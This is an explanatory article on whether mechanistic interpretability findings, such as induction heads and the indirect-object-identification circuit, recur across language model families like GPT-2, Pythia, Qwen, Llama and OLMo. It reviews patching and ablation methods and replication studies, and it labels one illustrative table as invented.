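# Do mechanisms found in one pretrained language model reappear in other model families?

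## What it means to find the same mechanism in another language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network arrives at those scores. They study which internal parts are involved, what information passes between them, and how the output changes when they disturb those parts. The work is slow, and researchers have mostly done it in one or two models at a time, very often GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They have then described their results as facts about language models in general.

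Whether a mechanism reappears across model families depends on what researchers find in models built by other developers. A model family here is a group of models from one developer that share a design, a tokenizer and most of their training data. A mechanism is an internal process by which a model produces a behaviour, described precisely enough to predict the effect of interventions. A circuit is the set of components and connections in one model that carries out a given task.

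### From a prompt to a prediction

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". The prompt also serves to introduce the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes. A common word such as "is" becomes one token, while "Colosseum" may become two or three. For each token, the model looks up a vector in its embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In a decoder-only transformer, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the information needed to produce "Rome" has to reach the last position, which is that of "in".

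Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. If a stands for the combined output of a layer's heads and m for the output of its MLP, the vector at a given position after L layers is

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

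The output matrix converts the final vector at "in" into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Apart from a normalisation step, the score for "Rome" is the sum of each component's contribution.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attention head has two parts that do separate jobs. The query-key part selects positions by comparing a query vector computed at "in" with a key vector computed at each position up to and including "in", then turning the matches into weights that add up to one. The output-value part determines what the head takes from the selected positions and what it writes at "in". If a head puts nearly all its weight on the last piece of "Colosseum", its output-value part might take only the information about location from that position's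 vector. Another head could have the same attention weights and copy something else.

Two models have no common coordinates for comparing their internals. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change a model's behaviour. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary too. Head 9 of layer 9 copies names in the smallest GPT-2, but that is no reason to expect the head with the same number in Llama to do so, so a researcher has to look for something with the same role.

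### What each method can establish

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP, inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measures how far the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". This gives causal evidence, but only about the difference between the two prompts. Components that respond to the sentence being in English, or to the need for a place name, behave alike in both runs, so patching does not detect them.

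The direction of copying also affects what the experiment shows. Inserting activations from the altered prompt into the original run shows which activations are necessary for the answer, while inserting original activations into the altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads can do the same job alone, disturbing only one changes nothing, so only the second kind of experiment reveals them.

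Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. A drop in performance shows that the behaviour depended on the component under those conditions, but not what the component was doing. Part of the drop may come from feeding later layers a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Using the average does not always avoid this problem. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, where no activation lies. Switching the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding algorithms, which *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites as a reason for its software toolkit to report several checks instead of one.

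The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the score of an output token, apart from its influence on later components. Multiplying the component's output by the output matrix gives its direct effect on the score of each token, including "Rome". Only components at the last position can have a direct effect, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, so an MLP that acts on "Colosseum" has none, even if the prediction depends heavily on it. Even at the last position, the direct effect can be a poor measure of a component's importance. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) took the 45 components with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and patched each one to measure its total effect. The two measures agreed only somewhat. One head had a large total effect almost entirely because other heads acted on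 its output.

With the logit lens, a researcher applies the output matrix to an intermediate residual stream and reads the result as a next-token prediction. This can show that "Rome" is already readable halfway through the network, but not that later layers use it. The method also relies on middle layers storing information in the same format as the last layer. That assumption seems tolerable in GPT-2, where *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the lens with direct effects and got largely similar results. It is much less tolerable in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Rai and colleagues report that in over half of BLOOM's earlier layers, the top token is often just the input token again. So if the lens shows no sign in BLOOM of a mechanism found in GPT-2, the mechanism may still be there and the lens may have failed to detect it.

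A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, for instance whether a landmark is in Italy. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but later layers may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also describe a useful control, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe, because a flexible enough classifier can fit even meaningless labels.

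### The model families

Eight model families appear often in this literature, and anyone can download their weights. They differ in ways that affect whether a mechanism could recur unchanged.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. The other seven use rotary positions, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so position affects the attention weights without a position vector in the stream. A GPT-2 mechanism that reads the position vector therefore can't work the same way in Llama. In GPT-J and Pythia, the heads and the MLP in each layer take the same input in parallel, so only MLPs in later layers can use what those heads write. With grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share keys and values, so patching one head's values also affects the other heads that share them.

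A model has tied embeddings when its embedding and output matrices are the same. In a tied model, a head can raise a token's score just by copying its embedding, whereas in an untied model the embedding must first be translated to match the output matrix. Tokenizers also differ in whether they encode a number like 365 as one token or three, which changes the input to an addition mechanism.

| Family | Developer | Positions | Layers | Keys and values | Embeddings | Numbers |
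|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | learned | sequential | one set per head | tied | irregular chunks |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | rotary | parallel | one set per head | untied | irregular chunks |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | rotary | parallel | one set per head | untied | irregular chunks |
| Llama | Meta | rotary | sequential | shared in all Llama 3 models | untied, except some small models | single digits; up to three digits from Llama 3 |
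| Mistral (7B) | Mistral AI | rotary | sequential | shared | untied | single digits |
| Qwen | Alibaba | rotary | sequential | shared from Qwen2 | tied in small models | single digits |
| Gemma | Google | rotary | sequential | shared from Gemma 2 | tied | single digits |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | rotary | sequential | one set per head in most sizes | mostly untied | irregular chunks; up to three digits from OLMo 2 |

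Smaller differences between models can make a measurement less accurate. Gemma 2, for example, caps its final scores, so the contributions of its components no longer add up to them exactly. The tools have also been tested more on GPT-2, the oldest family, than on the others. By July 2026, Seth and colleagues had tested six of the thirteen circuit-finding algorithms in their toolkit across GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but had validated the other seven only on GPT-2, with a single task.

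### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. It comes from work on image networks by Chris Olah and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the early layers of many networks contain curve detectors built from analogous circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that if the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from small models transfers to the models people use. If it is false, they argue, small models may still teach some general principles, but researchers should shift their effort to automated methods that work directly on the models of interest.

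*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) argues that if the differences it found between models of about one billion parameters persist in frontier models, a circuit worked out in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large, Claude or GPT-4. Assuming that the differences persist is a large assumption, since the study includes no models of that size.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis in tiny networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a setting where they could know the right answer. The easiest case is addition on a clock with 113 hours. Earlier work had shown that a network can turn each number a into an angle, 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and combine the two input angles. It then scores every candidate answer c by the cosine of 2πk(a+b−c)/113, which is largest when c is correct. A network usually uses several values of k at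 once. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is one instance of a procedure that works for any finite group, and that networks of different architectures repeatedly learned that procedure.

Networks with different random starting values learned different counterparts of k, and the number they learned and the order in which they learned them also varied. The three researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, meaning shared principles with a somewhat arbitrary implementation, and against strong universality, meaning the same features and circuits in all similarly trained models. It is hard to say how far this finding carries over to language, because language has no exact solution to check a network against.

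Barez and colleagues draw the distinction differently, defining weak universality as convergence on similar algorithms and strong universality as convergence of the internal representations themselves. They find decent support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. The evidence for the strong form is mainly similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. Because the terms are so unsettled, "is universality true?" is not a very good question. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, objects that the literature mostly treats universality as a single yes-or-no question.

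### Same behaviour, same component, same algorithm

Reports that a finding "holds in other models" can mean at least three things. The least demanding is that the models show the same behaviour, such as completing the prompt with "Rome". Outputs are enough to establish this, but they reveal little about how the models produce them. Chughtai and colleagues' networks first memorised their training examples and only much later learned the general procedure, so the same network gave the same correct answers to those examples in two different ways. Something similar happens within a single language model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants, looked for a circuit in each, and found that a circuit from one variant accounted for the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

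A second claim is that both models contain the same kind of component, such as a head with a recognisable attention pattern. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed heads that attend to the immediately preceding token through the training of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. The heads emerged at nearly the same point in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. As Trott acknowledges, this is about the easiest comparison possible, because the models share one family and one set of training data. He also notes that he identified the heads by where they attend and did not test how they affect the model's predictions. The query-key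 and output-value parts of a head are separate, so heads with the same attention pattern may have different effects.

The most demanding claim is that two models run the same algorithm, meaning that they go through the same intermediate steps, whichever components carry them out. Suppose the hypothesis is that the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" contains the location by the middle layers, and that attention heads then copy the location to "in". The hypothesis predicts that replacing that vector with the Louvre's in a middle layer will change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", and that doing so near the final layer, after the heads have copied the location, will have no effect. If both predictions hold in two models, the models run the same algorithm at this level of description, even if the replacement stops having an effect at layer 15 in one and layer 25 in the other.

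Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The circuits may also match or differ in position, when they form during training, how they connect to other components, and the geometry of their weights. These comparisons don't show why the two models turned out alike. One possible reason is that they were trained on much the same web pages.

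## How a mechanism is tested in a new model family

Replicating a mechanism in another model family takes about eight steps. The steps come from different studies, often because someone had previously done that step wrong. The example here tests whether a claim about GPT-2 small also holds in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers with 12 query heads each.

### Restating the claim and preparing the prompts

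GPT-2 small contains induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's score as the next prediction. Given "river chair apple smoke. river chair apple", it attends from the second "apple" to "smoke". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that this takes two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at the position of "smoke" that the preceding token was "apple", and the induction head's query-key part uses that information to attend to "smoke".

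In GPT-2 small the previous-token head is head 11 of layer 4, and the best-known induction heads are heads 1 and 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6. Those numbers mean nothing in Qwen. The portable version of the claim is that the model has heads which

- (a) attend from a repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence,
- (b) raise the score of the token they attend to, and
- (c) depend for (a) on an earlier head that attends one position back.

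An experiment could contradict any of these.

The researcher then checks that Qwen completes such sequences correctly, and picks a measure that ablation can change. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these copying prompts right and 0% of simple sums. No ablation can lower a score of zero. When accuracy is near 100%, removing a head may make the model much less confident without changing any of its top answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which still changes in both cases.

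Many studies keep only the prompts that the model gets right. For example, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, dropped every prompt on which the model did not predict the plural pronoun they were studying. This is sensible, but the selection can change the result. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads had to be removed before Pythia-6.9B lost 80% of its accuracy on facts. The count was 4 on the 357 facts that this model got right and 93 on the 84 facts that all three Pythia sizes got right. A comparison between families should therefore use prompts that both models get right, in the same format. Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer, so some of the difference between their results could come from the format.

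Researchers also have to rebuild the prompts for the new tokenizer. Patching copies activations position by position, which requires two prompts of equal length in tokens, and a word that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in Qwen. Huang drew words from a pool of single-token words and checked that adding the answer did not change how the tokenizer split the prompt, since merges can cross the boundary between prompt and answer. On one custom dataset, the toolkit built by Seth and colleagues discarded 69 of 334 prompt pairs because their lengths did not match. The words that pass such filters are probably shorter and more common than average, and each tokenizer skews the sample differently. Using only words that are single tokens in both vocabularies avoids at least the second problem.

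### Scoring every head

The researcher now runs Qwen on half of the prompts and gives each of its 336 query heads an induction score, which is its average attention from the last token to the word that should come next. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses several such scores, including ones for induction, attending to the previous token and attending to duplicates. These scores are based on what a head does on actual text, not on its layer or head number, so they can be applied to a new design fairly easily.

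Scores calculated from the weights alone are much riskier, partly because some models use rotary positions. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, combined each head's query and key matrices into a single matrix M, so that the attention score between positions i and j before the softmax is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, ignoring any rotary rotation. Li measured how far M acts like a rotation by dividing the summed imaginary parts of its eigenvalues by their summed sizes. In four models without rotary positions, including GPT-2 small, the strongest previous-token heads typically fell around the 14th to 26th percentile of their own model on this measure. In two Pythia models and Llama 3 8B, which have rotary positions, they fell around the 79th to 89th.

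According to Li, a GPT-2 head can find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors, which takes no rotation, while a Llama head has to use the rotation. This agrees with *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), where the positional heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B stand out by using the fastest rotary frequencies. A weight test tuned on GPT-2 would discard the Llama heads it is meant to find. Seven models is a small sample, though, and only one was a fully rotary design.

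Tied embeddings can make a weight test succeed trivially. A standard test for copying multiplies the embedding matrix E, an attention head's output-value matrix and the output matrix, then counts the product's positive eigenvalues. In models with tied embeddings, which include GPT-2 and OPT according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the output matrix is E transposed. If a head in such a model passes every vector through unchanged, the product is EEᵀ, which cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so the head gets a perfect copying score without having learned anything about tokens.

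The query-key part has the same weakness. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested whether a GPT-2 head matches a token's output vector with the same token's input vector. A good match was weak evidence, because the head could have been matching any two similar vectors. The study repeated the test with input vectors on both sides and found a much weaker match, which ruled out that explanation. Small Qwen models also tie their input and output embeddings, so they need this control.

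A weight test can also go wrong if it ignores normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts a vector's mean before rescaling it, while Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which only rescales. Both also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which the test has to include. Li checked these adjustments by rebuilding each model's attention scores from the adjusted matrices. In rotary models, this check works only for a position's score with itself, because the rotation cancels there.

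### Random heads of the same number and depth

Among 336 heads, a few will score well on almost any test, so the chosen heads need a comparison group. Huang picked the five GPT-2 heads that damaged copying most when ablated. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The average effect was 0.029 for the first group and 0.051 for the second, and no set in either group reached 0.412.

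The depth-matched sets matter because early heads tend to be important for everything. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, and none is among the known induction heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by damage alone would therefore have missed the mechanism even in the model where researchers described it, which is a strong argument for scoring heads against the definition before ablating them.

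Venkatesh's Qwen result is open to a similar doubt. Ablating a single key-value head in the first layer destroyed nearly all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's recall of facts, whereas Pythia-1.4B withstood dozens of ablations. The controls were heads in other layers, but the other key-value head in the first layer would have been a fairer control, since losing half of that layer's keys and values might harm performance on any task.

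### Interventions

The Qwen result also shows the effect of grouped-query attention on what counts as one head. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only 2 sets of keys and values. If query head h belongs to group g, its output at position j, before the output matrix, is

z_h(j) = Σᵢ α_h(j,i) v_g(i),

where α_h(j,i) is the head's own attention weight on position i and v_g(i) is a value vector that it shares with five other heads. One ablation of a key-value head in Qwen may therefore remove as much as six ablations in Pythia. In TransformerLens, a software library common in this field, the keys and values stay in their shared form until the attention calculation, so an edit before that point reaches the whole group. The library also has a setting that ungroups them. The simplest way to disturb one query head is to edit z_h itself.

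The edit has to come before the output matrix, because that matrix mixes the heads together. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the result after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output. Its measured effects were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. The same error gave a correlation of 0.001 in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2.

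Even a correct ablation may understate a head's role, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing head, or it may overstate that role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B on sums with clock times. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Many papers would have called it a time-addition head on this evidence alone.

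Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head carried general context, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. Across Qwen, Llama and Mistral, none of the head sets that Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. The tests covered roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the method may miss some kinds of transferable state.

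For induction heads, claim (b) does predict a transfer. The researcher runs "river chair apple cloud. river chair apple", saves the outputs of the candidate heads at the last token, and inserts them into the run with "smoke". The scores should shift from "smoke" towards "cloud".

### Held-out prompts and rules fixed in advance

The prompts used to choose the heads can't also be used to test them. Huang split 200 prompts in half, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves. The evidence was weaker that the five heads matter more for copying than for sums. They seemed to, but the p-value was 0.078, so Huang committed to one larger rerun, which gave 0.274. The same comparison in DistilGPT2 gave 0.001. Without the commitment, it would have been easy to report only the favorable result.

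Researchers also need to write down, before the test, what will count as failure. Li recorded a prediction that induction heads would have strongly directional query-key matrices, found the opposite, and reported that the prediction had failed. For a later set of tests, Quirke counted a null result against the claim only if the model got enough prompts right and the intervention measurably changed its output. One Llama test did not meet those conditions, so Quirke counted it neither for nor against the claim.

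This table shows how the Qwen test might come out. **All the numbers are invented.** The candidates are all heads with an induction score above 0.40 on the first half of the prompts, and the other rows use the second half.

| Measurement | Rule fixed beforehand | Pass | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right word ranked first, no intervention | at least 80%, or the test is void | 98% | 96% | 43% |
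| Candidate heads found | at least 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Fall in their induction score after ablating earlier previous-token heads | at least 50% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Drop in log-probability after ablating the candidates | above 99% of depth-matched random sets | 1.90 (limit 0.35) | 0.12 (limit 0.31) | 0.20 (limit 0.33) |
| Shift from "smoke" to "cloud" after patching | at least 50% of the full difference | 68% | 4% | 22% |

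In the failure column, Qwen has heads with the right attention pattern, and they depend on previous-token heads as expected, so claims (a) and (c) hold. But the heads contribute almost nothing to the answer, so (b) is false and Qwen must copy words some other way. The inconclusive model gets most of the prompts wrong, so its weak results further down can't count against the claim.

Results can also be mixed. If ablation had little effect but patching shifted the scores by 60%, other heads might be compensating for the ablation. The researcher should set a rule in advance that this combination is inconclusive, or they will be tempted to call it a pass.

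### Five ways in which a finding can carry over

Passing the test shows that heads in the two models have the same function, which Trott calls functional correspondence. Trott's other four kinds of correspondence are developmental (when the components form in training), positional (their depth, in layers or as a fraction of the network), relational (their connections to other components) and configurational (the geometry of their weights).

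The relation between previous-token heads and induction heads carried over from GPT-2 small to Pythia-410m, although the rotation measure shows that the geometry of the previous-token heads did not. Li compared what every earlier head writes with what each induction head's query-key matrix responds to. In GPT-2 small, the known previous-token head ranked first for all three induction heads tested. In Pythia-410m, a single previous-token head ranked first for three induction heads.

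Trott's Pythia study, in which previous-token heads formed at consistent times but in varying layers, tested the developmental and positional kinds. Each model read ten English stories at 16 checkpoints during training. With A_h(i, i−1) for the attention that head h pays from token i to the token before it, a head's score on a sentence of n tokens was

R_h = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i−1).

In a single curve fitted to all the models, the onset fell between 512 and 2,000 steps. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores. The only pattern in the heads' positions was that later layers had less previous-token attention on average.

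The agreement in timing is a bit less impressive than the correlations suggest. Each early Pythia checkpoint has twice the step count of the one before, so "the same time" means within a factor of about two, and any curves that rise steeply at the same checkpoint will correlate highly. Nobody outside Alibaba or Meta can repeat the test on Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, because neither company published checkpoints from the middle of pretraining.

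### One pipeline on six families

Automated circuit discovery lets a researcher skip most of the manual work. Seth and colleagues ran one method, with the same settings, on two tasks in six models from different families, including Microsoft's Phi-2. The method uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output, then keeps the highest-scoring components. One task was to supply the right name at the end of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other was to complete a span of years with a year later than the first.

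To measure faithfulness, they disturbed everything outside the circuit and calculated

F = (circuit − altered) / (clean − altered),

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer: with only the circuit intact, on the altered prompt, and on the clean prompt. A value of 1 means full recovery. The patching version gives the outside components their activations from the altered prompt, and the ablation version sets them to zero. Stability is the overlap between circuits found on different samples of prompts, calculated as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

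| Model | Patching: names / years | Ablation: names / years | Stability: names / years | Against a random circuit, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.92 | 2.1 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.54 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 3.4 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 7.2 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.24 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 1.2 times |
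| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.88 | no ratio |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 3.2 times |

Where no ratio is given, the random circuit did not favour the right answer. The same was true for every model on the years task.

The patching figures are weaker evidence of replication across the six families than they appear, because the circuits are very large. At this setting the method keeps about 70% of all components, for example 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. Two random selections of that size would have a stability of about 0.54. A stability of 0.80 means that two circuits share about 89% of their components, compared with 70% by chance. In Gemma, the names circuit recovers everything under patching but only a quarter under ablation, and it does barely better than a random circuit.

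More importantly, the method returns a circuit of the requested size for any model, whatever algorithm that model runs. High faithfulness shows that the components it kept are enough to produce the behaviour under that particular disturbance, but not that the parts of Llama's circuit have the same roles as the parts of GPT-2's. Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on the names task in GPT-2 small and compared each method's top 15 components with the 15 heads that earlier work had identified by hand. The method in the table recovered 60% of those heads. Another method scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation but recovered none of them, since 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs. If two circuits this different can both count as faithful in one model, similar scores in two models are weak evidence that the models share a mechanism.

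## Circuits for whole tasks, compared across families

Researchers comparing the roles of components across families have mostly used tasks that others had already analyzed by hand in GPT-2 small, especially indirect object identification and greater-than.

### The two tasks in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the names task that Seth and colleagues ran in six models. The correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice. Researchers usually measure the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus that of "John".

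Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained GPT-2 small's answer with 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main steps are these:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, pick up the same repetition. Both kinds write into the residual stream that this name has occurred before.
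2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring that information over.
3. Name mover heads at the last position use the information in their queries, which lowers their attention to "John". Most of it goes to "Mary" instead, and the heads copy the name they attend to, raising its score.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when researchers ablate the ordinary ones. Overall, the model detects the repeated name, excludes it and copies the other name.

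In the greater-than task, a model completes a span of years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit ending above 32 is correct, so researchers measure performance by subtracting the total probability of 00 to 32 from that of 33 to 99. In GPT-2 small, attention heads carry the start year to the last position, where late MLPs raise the scores of endings above the start year's.

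### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. They started with the heads that had the largest direct effect on the answer and worked backwards to the heads that influence them. They found every kind of component that the circuit has in GPT-2 Small.

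The negative heads, however, behaved differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, so they also lower the score of the right one. GPT-2 Medium has a single active negative head, which attends only to the second mention of the subject. This head therefore helps the model choose the right name, and it contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

Curt Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit through Pythia in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, in sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and over 300 billion tokens of training. They worked out the circuit in the finished Pythia-160M and found much the same three steps. They then gave each step a score at many checkpoints:

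score = (effect of ablating the heads named in the step) / (effect of ablating everything that could feed the same target)

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically even when the heads changed. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion.

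The match with GPT-2 is not perfect. Pythia-160M does the task without duplicate token heads, and its copy suppression heads, the counterpart of GPT-2's negative heads, help with the task. Tigges and colleagues also warn that they studied only one family. But the account they tested came from GPT-2, so finding it in Pythia is a fairly detailed replication across families.

### Four tasks in three models of one billion parameters

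In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Yongzhong Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on IOI, greater-than, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a named person lives in. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token through 8 of the 64 MLPs in each layer, so it uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token. Every word in the prompts was a single token in all three tokenizers.

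Xu first screened heads by where they attend. A candidate name mover, for example, is a head that attends from the last position much more to the indirect object than to either mention of the subject. Xu then replaced the outputs of the selected heads with their averages. For the task-specific screens, which select five heads each, Xu compared the resulting damage with the damage from doing the same to ten random sets of five heads in the same layers.

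The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Where Xu drew ten random sets, the average change for those sets is in brackets.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IOI, accuracy before ablation** | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Candidate name movers | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
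| Candidate S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| **Greater-than, accuracy before ablation** | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Heads attending to the start year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Previous-token heads | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |

Xu concludes that the same method works across models but finds different circuits in them. By Xu's count, no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same most important set of heads with a similar effect. That count is a little strict, because on the city task previous-token heads were the most important set in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38).

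The differences on IOI are also smaller than the accuracy figures suggest. A prompt counted as correct only if the right name outscored every other token, and OLMoE often ranked a word that isn't a name first. All three models preferred the right name to the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. Ablating the S-inhibition candidates in OLMoE cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so heads of this kind contribute in OLMoE as well as in the other two models.

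The name mover result in Pythia 1B is odd, since Tigges and colleagues had found that name movers and copy suppression heads account for most of the behaviour in this family. The discrepancy probably arises because the two studies selected heads differently. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads that passed a functional test and whose ablation reduced the model's performance. Xu selected heads by attention alone, which can't distinguish a name mover from a negative head that also attends to "Mary". Backup heads may also have compensated for the ablated ones. When Xu ablated the name mover and S-inhibition candidates together, Pythia's accuracy fell by 53 points and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one. The late part of the GPT-2 circuit therefore seems to exist in Pythia 1B.

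The previous-token heads are better evidence of a real difference. Without them, Pythia gets fewer than one in ten IOI prompts right, and this can't be general damage, because its greater-than accuracy doesn't change. OLMo does slightly better on IOI without them than with them. On greater-than, five heads are crucial in Pythia, but ablating the corresponding five in OLMo lowers the logit difference by 1.98 and almost never changes the answer. OLMo may have backups for these heads, or it may divide the task among more than five, and Xu's test can't distinguish these explanations.

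In OLMoE, previous-token heads had the largest effect on every task except IOI. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build other computations on top of these heads, but acknowledges that this is only a hypothesis for now. The evidence comes from one model, and on the greater-than task previous-token heads led by only 1.4 points (6.0 to 4.6).

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can barely do IOI, preferring the right name on 57% of prompts and ranking it first on 13%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The two results are hard to reconcile because the prompts are so similar, but GPT-2 was not among the three models Xu compared.

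### Comparing two numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which call for yes or no instead of a year. Six models got at least 98% of them right. The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then restored the original output of one attention head at a time and measured how much of the model's original preference between yes and no came back.

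They also plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation, to see at which layer the "yes" prompts separate from the "no" prompts.

| Model | Share restored by the strongest head | By the second strongest | Separation before the strongest head's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | no |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | no |
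| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | partly, from layer 18 |

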